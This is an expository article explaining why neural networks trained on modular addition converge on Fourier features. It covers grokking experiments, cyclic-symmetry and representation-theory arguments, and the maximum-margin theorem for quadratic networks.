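# Why trained networks converge on Fourier features for modular addition

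## Modular addition, Fourier features and what needs explaining

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed whole number p, called the modulus. The sum of a and b is the remainder when a + b is divided by p, written (a + b) mod p. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 12. Since 2022, researchers have used modular addition as a test case for neural networks, because the whole task fits in a table of p rows and p columns and the networks that solve it are small enough to analyze in detail. They usually find that the weights attached to the numbers 0 to p − 1, plotted in order, form sine and cosine waves, although nobody built waves into the data, the network or the training rule. These weights are called Fourier features, after Fourier analysis, the mathematics of writing lists of numbers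 as sums of waves. There are now several explanations of why training produces them, but they do not all explain the same thing.

### The task and the network

Here p stands for an odd prime except where a different modulus appears, and the running example is p = 7. The numbers run from 0 to 6, the addition table has 49 entries, and 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. Each number enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries, all 0 except for a 1 in the number's own position, so 5 becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Any two different one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so 5 is no closer to 6 than to 2, and the network starts with no information about order or distance.

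The simplest network for the task has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit, or neuron, has three lists of p weights: u for the first input, v for the second and w for the output. (Some designs share one input list, so that u = v, and others keep them separate.) A one-hot input picks a single entry out of its list, so the neuron's summed input for the pair (a, b) is just u(a) + v(b). The neuron passes this sum through an activation function σ. Common choices are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and squaring, which gives a quadratic network. The score for each possible answer c, its logit, adds up the contributions of all the neurons:

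logit(c) = Σ w(c) · σ(u(a) + v(b))

If a squaring neuron has u(5) = 0.3, v(4) = 0.5 and w(2) = 2, then on the input (5, 4) it adds 2 × 0.8² = 1.28 to the logit for the answer 2. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights in small steps to raise the probability of the right answer. Many experimenters add weight decay, which shrinks all weights toward zero at each step. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1, the decay multiplies every weight by 0.999 per step, so a weight that received no gradient from the data would fall to 37% of its size in 1,000 steps.

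Researchers look for waves in a trained network with the discrete Fourier transform (DFT), which rewrites a list of p numbers as a constant plus (p − 1)/2 waves of the form A cos(2πkx/p + φ). The frequency k is the number of cycles the wave completes over the list, A is its amplitude, and the phase φ is its shift along the cycle. For p = 7, the result is one constant and three pairs of amplitude and phase, or seven numbers in total, the same as in the original list. The transform loses no information, and any list of weights can be written this way, so saying that a network has Fourier features means that its weights are concentrated in a few frequencies. The list 1, 0.623, −0.223, −0.901, −0.901, −0.223, 0.623 is a pure cosine, with all its strength at k = 1. By contrast, the one-hot list for 5 has the same amplitude, 2/7, at all three frequencies.

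### How waves add numbers

Put each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p. With p = 7 and k = 1, the number 5 sits at 5/7 of a turn and 4 at 4/7. Their angles add up to 9/7 of a turn, which is the same place as 2/7, so the circle does the wrapping around by itself. To read off the answer, score each candidate c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only if k(a + b − c) is a multiple of p. For a prime p and a frequency k between 1 and p − 1, that happens only at the right answer. The scores for 5 + 4 mod 7 are these:

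| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |

At k = 1 the right answer scores 0.377 higher than the next-best answers, 1 and 3. The other two frequencies give the same scores in a different order, so no frequency does better alone than another. The lead from a single frequency is 1 − cos(2π/p), which shrinks quickly as p grows and is only 0.0015 at p = 113. Adding frequencies together widens the lead, because different frequencies give their highest wrong scores to different answers. With all three in the example, every wrong answer scores −0.5 and the lead is 3.5. *From Approximation to Emergence*,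 a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that shared waves can represent the whole addition table without a separate record of each entry.

A network has no operation for adding angles, but school trigonometry supplies a substitute. Writing ω for 2πk/p,

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb),

and a similar identity gives the sine. The score for c is then cos(ω(a + b)) cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b)) sin(ωc), a weighted sum whose weights are themselves waves over c, which an output layer can compute directly. The only nonlinear step is the product of a wave in a and a wave in b. A squaring neuron provides it, since (x + y)² contains 2xy.

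### What researchers found in trained networks

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a two-layer transformer of width 128 on tables of operations modulo 97, with each number represented as an abstract symbol. In their best-known run, on modular division with half the table as training data, accuracy on the training pairs came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out pairs took nearly a million. They named this delayed generalization "grokking". That run used no weight decay, but in tests on another task, composing permutations of five objects, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed compared with most other interventions. They also plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and found the numbers arranged in a circle, which was only a hint of what the network computed.

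Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a trained network does the computation. They trained their main network, a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons and p = 113, on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for 40,000 passes through the data, with weight decay. It generalized after about 10,000 passes. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength in the input weights, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of five cosine scores, one for each of these frequencies, accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), waves of one frequency and their products explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

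A good fit alone could be a coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Keeping only those five lowered it by 70%, which suggests that the rest was noise. The frequencies vary with the random start. Four further runs each settled on a different set of three or four, and removing those frequencies made the network worse than uniform guessing. Using several frequencies helps separate the right answer from wrong ones. In the main network, frequency 14 alone gives an answer that is off by 8 a score of 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's. Frequency 35 gives the same wrong answer −0.990, so the two scores nearly cancel.

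The transformer was still a complicated object, with attention as well as a hidden layer. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, reduced the setting to a quadratic network with one hidden layer and wrote down weights that solve the task. Every neuron gets one frequency and three phases:

u(a) = cos(ωa + φᵤ), v(b) = cos(ωb + φᵥ), w(c) = cos(ωc + φ_w)

Squaring u(a) + v(b) produces a constant, a wave in 2a, a wave in 2b, a wave in a − b and the useful one, cos(ω(a + b) + φᵤ + φᵥ). Multiplying that last term by w(c) gives, among other things,

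½ cos(ω(a + b − c) + φᵤ + φᵥ − φ_w).

If a neuron's output phase equals the sum of its two input phases, the phases drop out of one term, leaving the cosine score. The other terms still depend on the phases. When the network has many neurons per frequency with random input phases, these other terms cancel across neurons, while the cosine scores add.

Gromov then trained such networks and found nearly the same weights. They were periodic, at the same frequencies, and the values of φᵤ + φᵥ − φ_w clustered tightly around zero. At the end of training, the weights still had some strength at other frequencies. The trained networks also needed less width than the formulas to reach perfect accuracy, since training can tune the phases to cancel better than random ones do. Gromov's networks grokked under plain gradient descent on a squared loss, with about half the table as training data and no weight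 decay, whereas the transformers of Nanda and colleagues failed to generalize without weight decay or another form of regularization. An explanation that depends on weight decay can therefore apply to those transformers but not to Gromov's networks.

Later experiments found the same pattern in other designs. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 512 ReLU neurons with shared input weights at p = 23, and a single cosine fitted each neuron's weights almost perfectly. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports single-frequency neurons in a network of 1,024 with separate input weights, at the composite modulus 15. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) finds that a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* describes the first-layer neurons well in every network it covers, with or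 without attention. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) finds that networks trained at p = 31 rely on a small set of input frequencies under more than one learning rule.

### What an explanation has to explain

None of this explains why training converges on Fourier features. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a clock. To find the time five hours after 9 o'clock, a person can count up hour by hour, add 5 and subtract 12, remember the answer or picture the hand turning. All four methods work, so the fact that one works is no evidence that a given learner will use it.

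A network can do modular addition without Fourier features. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) constructs a quadratic network that works as a lookup table, with two neurons for each pair (a, b). Both neurons have weight 1 at position a of the first input list. At position b of the second list, one has weight 1 and the other −1. Their output weights at the right answer are ¼ and −¼. On the pair (a, b), they add (2² − 0²)/4 = 1 to the right logit. On any other pair, the two squares are equal and cancel. With 2p² neurons, or 98 for p = 7, the network gets every entry right, and the same construction would work for a table of random numbers. Its weights are one-hot lists up to sign and scale, so their strength is spread evenly over all frequencies.

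Waves generalize to unseen pairs and a lookup table does not, but this cannot fully explain why networks learn waves. He et al. and Edelman et al. trained on the full table, with no held-out pairs, and waves appeared even though memorizing would have been perfectly accurate. Gradient descent can also reach solutions without waves. The main transformer in Nanda et al. memorized its training pairs in the first 1,400 passes without using the five frequencies it later relied on. An explanation must therefore show why training leads to solutions with waves, either directly or after memorization.

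That question has four parts: why waves appear at all, why each neuron has only one frequency, why the phases align, and what the network does with the waves after the first layer. Answering one can leave the others open.

The lookup table's logits are 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest, which is what the cosine scores of all frequencies add up to after rescaling and a constant shift. The same outputs can therefore come from neurons with one frequency each or from neurons that each contain every frequency, so the outputs alone don't determine which kind training will produce. Training does not guarantee single-frequency neurons either. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, studied a network with a single ReLU neuron trained on the full table. For every prime p ≥ 5, there is a positive probability that a random start leads to a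 neuron that switches off permanently or stays active on just one table entry. In the simplest such case, each frequency ends with an equal share of the strength, 2/(p − 1), which is a third at p = 7. One neuron cannot solve the task, so the result does not contradict what researchers see in wide networks, but it does rule out the idea that gradient descent reduces every neuron to one frequency regardless of its starting weights and its neighbors.

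Phase alignment needs a separate explanation because the three lists of weights start out random and independent. If a neuron's output phase is off by half a turn, its useful term becomes −½ cos(ω(a + b − c)), which lowers the output for the right answer. If the phase errors were random across neurons, the useful terms would cancel along with the leftover terms, and the network would fail even if all its weights formed clean waves. When the two inputs share weights, alignment requires the output phase to be twice the input phase, and He and colleagues found this relationship in their neurons.

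Even perfect waves do not determine the later computation. He and colleagues calculated the logits of an idealized quadratic network with shared input weights, aligned phases and every frequency equally represented. The right answer gets the highest peak, but there are two peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 5 + 4 mod 7, these are the wrong answers 3 and 1. Transformers vary more. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found some whose logits depend only on a + b, the "clock", and others whose logits also depend on a − b, the "pizza". Both kinds start from numbers on a circle.

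## The argument from cyclic symmetry

Shifting a wave along the numbers 0 to p − 1 changes its phase but not its frequency. Addition modulo p also keeps its form when the numbers shift. According to the symmetry explanation of Fourier features, a network that learns a shift-symmetric task should end up with weights that behave simply under shifts, and waves do so more simply than any other lists of numbers. This property of waves follows from linear algebra, but it forces a trained network to use them only under conditions that addition networks do not fully meet.

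### Shifts of the addition table

Add s to the first number of a sum and t to the second, and the answer rises by s + t:

(a + s) + (b + t) = (a + b) + (s + t)  (mod p)

With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. Raising the 5 by 1 and the 4 by 2 gives 6 + 6 = 5, which is 3 more than 2. The rule that the result rises by the sum of the two increases, mod p, is enough to rebuild the whole table from the single entry 0 + 0 = 0.

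Mathematicians describe symmetries of this kind with groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into another element of the set. The operation must be associative, meaning (xy)z = x(yz). One element, the identity, must leave every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The numbers 0 to p − 1 form the cyclic group of order p under addition modulo p. Its identity is 0, and when p = 7 the inverse of 5 is 2. The group acts on one-hot vectors by shifting them. Again with p = 7, the element 1 turns the vector for 5 into the vector for 6, and the vector for 6 into the vector for 0.

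A function is invariant under a group if its output stays the same when the group acts on its input, and equivariant if its output changes correspondingly. For example, whether a photograph contains a cat is invariant under sliding the picture sideways, while the cat's position is equivariant. Modular addition is equivariant, which Ông and Bökman (2026), in *Inherent Trade-offs when Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-head Self-attention*, express as the condition that shifting both of a network's inputs by g should shift its list of logits by 2g. This is the case s = t of the rule above. It links only entries with the same difference a − b, so it determines the whole table only once one entry for each difference is known.

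### Why shifts lead to waves

A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The shifts of one-hot vectors give the regular representation. For p = 3 it consists of three matrices, for shifts by 0, 1 and 2:

```
      1 0 0           0 0 1            0 1 0
I  =  0 1 0     S  =  1 0 0     S²  =  0 0 1
      0 0 1           0 1 0            1 0 0
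```

Multiplying the list (x₀, x₁, x₂) by S gives (x₂, x₀, x₁), which moves each entry one place along and wraps the last around to the front. Three shifts restore the list, so S³ = I. Shifting by s and then by t has the same effect as shifting in the reverse order, so the shift matrices commute.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero list that the matrix only multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue. Bamieh (2018), in *Discovering Transforms*, derives the Fourier transform by looking for the eigenvectors of the shift, without assuming any waves at the start. Suppose Sx = λx. Since S moves every entry one place along, the equation means that xⱼ₋₁ = λxⱼ for every position j. Each entry is therefore the previous one times a fixed number μ = 1/λ, and the first entry determines the rest:

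x = x₀ · (1, μ, μ², …, μᵖ⁻¹)

After p steps the list arrives back at its first entry, so μᵖ = 1. Among real numbers, the only solution for odd p is μ = 1, which gives a constant list. Among complex numbers there are p solutions, μ = e^(2πik/p) for k = 0, 1, …, p − 1, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. Entry j of the eigenvector is then

e^(2πikj/p) = cos(2πkj/p) + i sin(2πkj/p),

a cosine wave and a sine wave of frequency k. For p = 3, with μ = e^(2πi/3) = −0.5 + 0.866i, the complete set is:

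| k | Eigenvector | Eigenvalue under S | Eigenvalue under S² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (1, μ, μ²) | μ² | μ |
| 2 | (1, μ², μ) | μ | μ² |

Because the eigenvalues of S are all different, every matrix that commutes with S has the same waves as its eigenvectors. Let M be such a matrix, and let x be an eigenvector of S with Sx = λx. Then S(Mx) = M(Sx) = λ(Mx). Only multiples of x satisfy this equation, so Mx is a multiple of x. Bamieh shows that the matrices that commute with S are exactly the circulant matrices, in which each column is the previous column shifted down by one place, and that their eigenvalues are the DFT of the first column. Waves are therefore the natural coordinates for the task, since any shift-symmetric linear operation just multiplies each frequency by its own number. *From Approximation to Emergence* checks this for a shift by s in one line. With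 ω = 2πk/p, e^(iω(a + s)) equals e^(iωs) times e^(iωa), so the shift changes a wave only by a constant factor.

Network weights are real numbers, so the complex waves for k and p − k have to combine into ordinary sines and cosines. At p = 3 the cosine list is (1, −0.5, −0.5) and the sine list is (0, 0.866, −0.866). Shifting the cosine gives (−0.5, 1, −0.5), which is −0.5 times the cosine plus 0.866 times the sine. This is the same wave a third of a turn further along. The waves of one frequency form a plane that every shift maps to itself, and no line within the plane has this property. In real numbers, the plane is therefore an irreducible representation, meaning one that does not split into smaller representations. At p = 7 the regular representation splits into one constant and three such planes, for seven dimensions in total. In complex numbers each plane splits again into two single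 waves. When a group's elements do not commute, some irreducible representations have more than one dimension even in complex numbers, as Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sequential Group Composition*.

The shift matrices are also present in the training data. If we fix the first number a and draw a grid with a 1 wherever a second number b meets its answer a + b, we get the matrix of a shift by a, up to the choice of whether rows or columns stand for the answers. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, use this to show that early gradients inherit the shift structure.

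### A theorem about invariant networks

*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) connects the eigenvectors of shift matrices to network weights, for networks that are invariant to a finite group. The input is a list x with one entry for each group element. Each neuron in the first layer has a list W of complex weights and applies an activation function to the weighted sum Wx. Shifting the input changes this sum in the same way as shifting the weights in the opposite direction.

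For the cyclic group, the theorem has three conditions. The network's output must stay the same under every shift of every input. Each neuron must have at least one nonzero weight. The network must also have what Marchetti and colleagues call unitary symmetries. This means that if two settings of the weights produce the same function, and each neuron's weights have the same norm in both, they differ only by a phase factor (a complex number of size 1) in each neuron. Under these conditions, every neuron's weight vector is a single complex wave times a constant. If there are also p neurons whose weight vectors are orthogonal to one another and each have squared norm p, then each frequency occurs exactly once, and the first layer computes the full Fourier transform, up to a phase factor for each frequency.

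Because the network is invariant, shifting all the weights by s does not change the function it computes, and it does not change the norm of any list of weights. By the unitary-symmetry condition, each neuron's shifted list is then the original list times a phase factor ρ(s). The list is therefore an eigenvector of every shift, and only waves have this property. Shifting by s and then by t multiplies the list by ρ(s)ρ(t), so the phase factors form a one-dimensional representation of the group.

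A neuron that outputs |Wx|² shows what the theorem rules out. For p = 3 and the wave W = (1, μ, μ²), the input (2, 1, 0) gives 3. The shifted input (0, 2, 1) also gives 3, because the shift only rotates Wx in the complex plane, which doesn't change |Wx|². With the one-hot weights (1, 0, 0), the same two inputs give 4 and 0.

The unitary-symmetry condition limits which networks qualify. A single neuron satisfies it if no other input near zero gives the same activation as zero. The squared absolute value passes this test, but a ReLU applied to the real part of the sum fails because it sends zero and all negative numbers to the same value. For deeper networks, Marchetti and colleagues require orthogonal weight lists in the first layer, a smooth activation with nonzero average curvature at zero, and later layers that act near zero like a weighted sum of the neurons with distinct nonzero weights.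 The weights must be distinct because neurons with equal weights can be mixed without changing the output. For example, two such neurons contribute |z₁|² + |z₂|², where z₁ and z₂ are their summed inputs, and replacing these with (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 leaves the total unchanged. The network therefore stays equally invariant, even if the original neurons held one frequency each and the new ones each hold both.

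Training produces approximate invariance at best. For this case Marchetti and colleagues proved a result about reading the group's table off the weights. When the weights are exact waves with value 1 at position 0, the weights at position 5 times the weights at position 4, neuron by neuron, equal the weights at position 2, because 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. Someone who did not know the group could find each sum by looking for the closest match. The method still gives the correct table if every shifted weight list lies closer than

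√(1/2 − L/p) / (√(p + L) + 1)

to a phase-rotated copy of the original list. Here L measures how far the weights are from orthogonal, and it must not exceed p/2. With perfect orthogonality, the permitted distance is 0.194 at p = 7, about 7% of the norm of the list. At p = 113 it is 0.061, only 0.6% of the norm, so the guarantee demands almost exact symmetry for moduli of the size researchers usually study.

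In practice the method tolerated more error. Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on pairs of lists, each a random list and a transformed copy, and recovered the correct tables for the cyclic group of order 6 and two other groups. When they added random noise to the copies, most of 20 runs still succeeded with a noise standard deviation of up to about 0.5, compared with 1 for the random lists. But the loss function in these experiments directly rewarded equal outputs for the two lists and penalized departures from orthogonality, whereas a network trained on addition is given only the right answers.

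### How well the theorem fits addition networks

The correct logits for a sum stay fixed only if one number rises by the same amount as the other falls. For example, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both equal 2 modulo 7. Any other combination of shifts changes the answer and therefore the correct logits, so a theorem about invariance does not apply.

The invariant part alone already gives something useful. Marchetti and colleagues extend their argument to inputs made up of several copies of the group, which covers a pair of one-hot vectors. If the first list of weights shifts forward while the second shifts back, both must pick up the same phase factor. The lists are then u(a) = U e^(iωa) and v(b) = V e^(−iωb), with constants U and V, and the neuron's output is

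|u(a) + v(b)|² = |U|² + |V|² + 2|U||V| cos(ω(a + b) + φ).

This depends on a + b and nothing else. A single complex neuron therefore produces the useful wave with no unwanted terms.

No single neuron with real weights is invariant, because the unwanted terms in Gromov's calculation change when a rises and b falls. Only the sum over many neurons, where the unwanted terms cancel, is invariant. The conclusion that each neuron must be a pure wave therefore does not apply to these networks. The version for deeper networks also allows at most p neurons, because no more than p lists of p numbers can be orthogonal to one another. The network of He and colleagues had over 20 times that many. Marchetti and colleagues name the complex weights as a limitation of their theory and leave the real case open.

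Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues later proved, in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026), that if a whole network is equivariant, then so is each of its layers, provided the weights are identifiable. Weights are identifiable if any others that produce the same function differ only by changes that cancel between layers, such as reordering the neurons; the theorem allows for inactive and duplicate neurons. Other researchers have established this property for the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and certain polynomials, but it is an open problem for ReLU. In a standard network, the symmetry acts on each hidden layer by reordering and rescaling its neurons. This is a looser requirement than in the invariance theorem, because a shift may turn one neuron into another instead of into a phase-rotated copy of itself. In that case, the theorem does not restrict the shape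 of the neuron's weight list.

Both theorems also assume symmetry over all input lists, whereas training on addition uses only one-hot vectors. To test whether this difference matters, Ông and Bökman trained a single attention layer with 32 heads (parallel units that each combine information from the inputs) to take three numbers and output the three pairwise sums, modulo 24 or 15. With only the ordinary loss for wrong answers, the layer learned the task without becoming equivariant. When they added a second loss that penalized departures from equivariance, the heads' weight matrices formed regular polygons that the shifts rotate, as their theory predicts. The network for modulus 15 also formed these patterns, but it got every training example right and every held-out example wrong. Ông and Bökman conclude that the patterns came from the second loss and not from the task.

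### What symmetry leaves open

A network can be perfectly equivariant and solve modular addition exactly without having one frequency per neuron. The lookup table of Morwani and colleagues is an example, since its neurons mix all frequencies. When its inputs shift by s and t, the two neurons for (a + s, b + t) take the roles of those for (a, b), and the answer shifts by s + t. This equivariance holds for arbitrary input vectors x and y, not only one-hot vectors, because the logit for c is the sum of x(a)y(b) over all pairs with a + b = c.

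Trained networks also contain some neurons that mix several frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) reports them in about a quarter of its runs at modulus 91. In one network, a group of these neurons combined the frequencies 7, 14, 21, 28, 35 and 42. Removing such a group barely changed the accuracy, so the network depended mainly on its single-frequency neurons. The mixed neurons do not, however, break the cyclic symmetry.

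The symmetry argument also doesn't explain why the phases align. Shifting any network's three weight lists by s, t and s + t leaves its total error on the full table unchanged. In a single-frequency neuron, the shifts lower the input phases φᵤ and φᵥ by ωs and ωt, and the output phase φ_w by ω(s + t), so the combination φᵤ + φᵥ − φ_w stays the same. This is the right quantity to examine, but symmetry doesn't constrain its value. A network whose neurons are all half a turn out of alignment has as many shifted copies as an aligned network, but its copies all give wrong answers.

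Another argument starts from the algebraic laws of addition instead of from shifts. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) assumes that the numbers lie on a continuous one-dimensional loop, on which a + b = b + a and (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) hold. It concludes that a network's internal vectors for the numbers form a closed helix, a curve that winds around several circles at once, with one frequency for each circle. This conclusion depends largely on the assumption of a continuous loop, which one-hot inputs do not supply. It also does little to predict how many frequencies a network will use, because the one-hot vectors themselves lie on a closed helix that winds at all (p − 1)/2 frequencies with equal strength.

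### Why no frequency has an advantage

For a prime p, the task has a further symmetry. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero r preserves addition, because r(a + b) = ra + rb. With p = 7 and r = 3, the entry 5 + 4 = 2 becomes 1 + 5 = 6, which is also correct. Multiplication changes the frequency of a wave: cos(2πka/p) becomes cos(2πk(ra)/p), which has frequency rk modulo p. Frequencies k and p − k count as the same. At p = 7, multiplying by 3 turns frequency 1 into 3, 3 into 2, and 2 into 1. For any prime, some choice of r turns any given nonzero frequency into any other. Bamieh's derivation has the same freedom, because starting from the shift by r places instead of one yields the same waves in a different order.

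A one-hot input treats all numbers alike, so a network cannot distinguish the original labels from the multiplied ones. Suppose a random start leads to a network that uses frequency 1. Rearranging the starting weights according to the multiplication gives another start, which is equally likely if the weights are independent draws from one distribution. Training on the full table from this second start follows the same steps with the labels changed, and it ends at frequency r. Averaged over random starts, every frequency is therefore equally common. The frequencies that appear in a particular run depend on its start and cannot be predicted from symmetry. Frequency 1 is no simpler for the network than frequency 40, even though it looks smoother on a plot.

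Consistent with this, McCracken and colleagues found a uniform distribution of frequencies when they trained networks from 100,000 random starts at the prime modulus 89. They also used the multiplication symmetry to rescale the numbers so that each neuron had frequency 1. After rescaling, neurons from a plain network and from two kinds of transformer looked much the same.

Symmetry predicts less when the modulus is composite, because multiplication by r is then reversible only if r shares no factor with the modulus. At 91 = 7 × 13, a reversible multiplication can turn frequency 1 into 2 but never into 7. Networks could therefore use multiples of 7 more or less often than other frequencies without breaking the symmetry. McCracken and colleagues found a uniform distribution of frequencies at 91 as well, which symmetry alone doesn't explain. But at modulus 66, they found that networks using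 frequency 22 or 33, both of which divide 66, had far fewer neurons at that frequency than at others.

The choices of frequencies can depend on one another even if each frequency is equally likely to be used. At modulus 91, networks that used frequency 2 were less likely to also use 1 or 4. Multiplying by r preserves such relations, since a frequency that is double another remains double afterward. The symmetry therefore allows these pairs to be less common but does not require it. McCracken and colleagues attribute the pattern to the loss, because related frequencies raise the logits of the same wrong answers.

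## The maximum-margin theorem

A network that uses Fourier features and a lookup table can both add perfectly and respect the symmetry of the task, but they differ in how large their weights must be to give confident answers. Morwani and colleagues proved that, among sufficiently wide quadratic networks, those with the widest gap between right and wrong answers for a given size of weights all share the same structure. Each neuron has one frequency and aligned phases, and the neurons together use every frequency. Training with a weak penalty on the weights should lead toward these networks, although known results about training only partly establish this.

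### Margin and the size of the weights

The margin on a single example is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. The margin on the whole addition table is the smallest of these margins, so it is positive only if the network gets every entry right.

Margin alone is not a fair basis for comparing networks, because scaling up the weights increases it. A network is homogeneous of degree ν if multiplying all its weights by a positive number s multiplies its logits by s^ν. A quadratic network without biases has degree 3 because squaring the weighted input contributes two factors of s and the output weight contributes the third. If such a network gives logits of 2, 1 and 0, doubling every weight makes them 16, 8 and 0. The margin rises from 1 to 8 and the probability of the first answer from 0.67 to 0.9997, though the answers keep the same ranking. A fair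 comparison therefore requires rescaling the weights to a fixed size. The normalized margin is the margin of the rescaled network, and the network that maximizes it also reaches a given margin with the smallest weights.

There are several ways to measure size. Morwani and colleagues join the three weight lists of neuron i into one list and take its ordinary length rᵢ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L2,3 norm of a network with m neurons is then

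(r₁³ + r₂³ + … + rₘ³)^(1/3).

The more familiar L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths. Replacing one neuron with two copies whose weights are 0.794 times the original ones leaves the network's function unchanged, because each copy produces half the original output (0.794³ ≈ 0.5). The sum of cubes also stays the same, but the sum of squares rises by 26%. The L2 norm therefore favors a few large neurons, while the L2,3 norm does not depend on how many neurons the same computation is split across. Edelman and colleagues call L2,3 the "natural" norm for squaring neurons, as L2 is for ReLU neurons, whose degree is 2.

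### Why training should favor a large margin

Classification networks usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Once a homogeneous network gets every example right, larger weights always lower this loss, so without a penalty there is no best finite network. With a penalty, training minimizes

average cross-entropy + λ · (norm)^r,

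where λ is the strength of the penalty and r is a fixed positive number. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, proved that as λ goes to zero, the normalized margin of the best network under this objective approaches the highest possible value. The result holds for any norm and any homogeneous network that can fit the data. They also proved that a network close to the optimum has a margin close to the maximum.

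They explain informally that, for a network of degree 3 with norm ρ and normalized margin γ, the objective is roughly exp(−ρ³γ) + λρ^r. At any given norm, a larger γ makes the first term smaller.

The penalty has to be weak because the margin measures only the worst example. Suppose two examples have gaps of 1 and 1.2 when the norm is 1. The first contributes roughly 1.2 times as much loss as the second, so both matter. When the norm ρ grows until ρ³ is 50, the gaps are 50 and 60, and the first contributes about 22,000 times as much. A weak penalty lets the weights grow until the worst example contributes almost all of the loss, so reducing the loss requires widening the smallest gap. When the logits are still close to zero, the loss depends on the average gap instead, which matters for the early training dynamics that He and colleagues study.

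Wei and colleagues' theorem describes the best network but does not guarantee that gradient descent finds it. They prove such a guarantee for infinitely wide networks trained with added noise, though it requires neurons of degree 2 and so does not cover squaring neurons, which have degree 3.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied gradient descent itself, with no penalty at all. They assume a loss with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy, and a moment in training at which the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is right. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never falls. For the exponential loss, a simple relative of cross-entropy, the smoothed version under gradient flow is

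log(1/loss) / (norm)^ν.

The loss goes to zero and the weights grow without limit, so the gap between the smoothed margin and the true one vanishes. The result holds for gradient descent with small enough steps on networks with smooth activations, such as squaring. For ReLU networks, Lyu and Li proved it only for gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps.

Any direction that the weights approach must satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the problem of finding the smallest weights with a margin of at least 1. A KKT point is the constrained version of a point with zero gradient. For linear models, every KKT point is a global optimum. For deeper networks this may not be true, and Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct examples where gradient descent misses the maximum margin. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) adds that even when one layer's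 weights reach a local optimum, it may not be global.

The margin also grows slowly. In a network of degree 3, the norm grows only like the cube root of the logarithm of training time. When Lyu and Li trained image classifiers at a constant learning rate, the margin kept rising slowly long after the networks had fitted the data. It rose much faster when they increased the learning rate as the loss fell.

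Together, these results do not prove that training on modular addition maximizes the L2,3 margin. Wei and colleagues' result allows the L2,3 norm but describes only the optimum, while Lyu and Li's describes training but only with the L2 norm. Neither result applies to Gromov's networks, which learned waves under a squared loss. This loss penalizes logits that overshoot their targets, so it does not push the weights to grow forever.

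### The theorem

Theorem 7 of Morwani and colleagues concerns quadratic networks with one hidden layer, no biases and separate weights for the two inputs. The modulus p is an odd prime, the data are the full addition table, and the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons. The highest possible margin at L2,3 norm 1 is then

√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)),

which is 0.017 for p = 7 and about 0.00046 for p = 71. Every network that reaches this margin has two properties. First, each neuron's weights are

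u(a) = A cos(ωa + φᵤ), v(b) = A cos(ωb + φᵥ), w(c) = A cos(ωc + φ_w),

with one frequency and one amplitude for all three lists and with φᵤ + φᵥ = φ_w. Second, each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron. (Neurons whose weights are all zero may also be present.)

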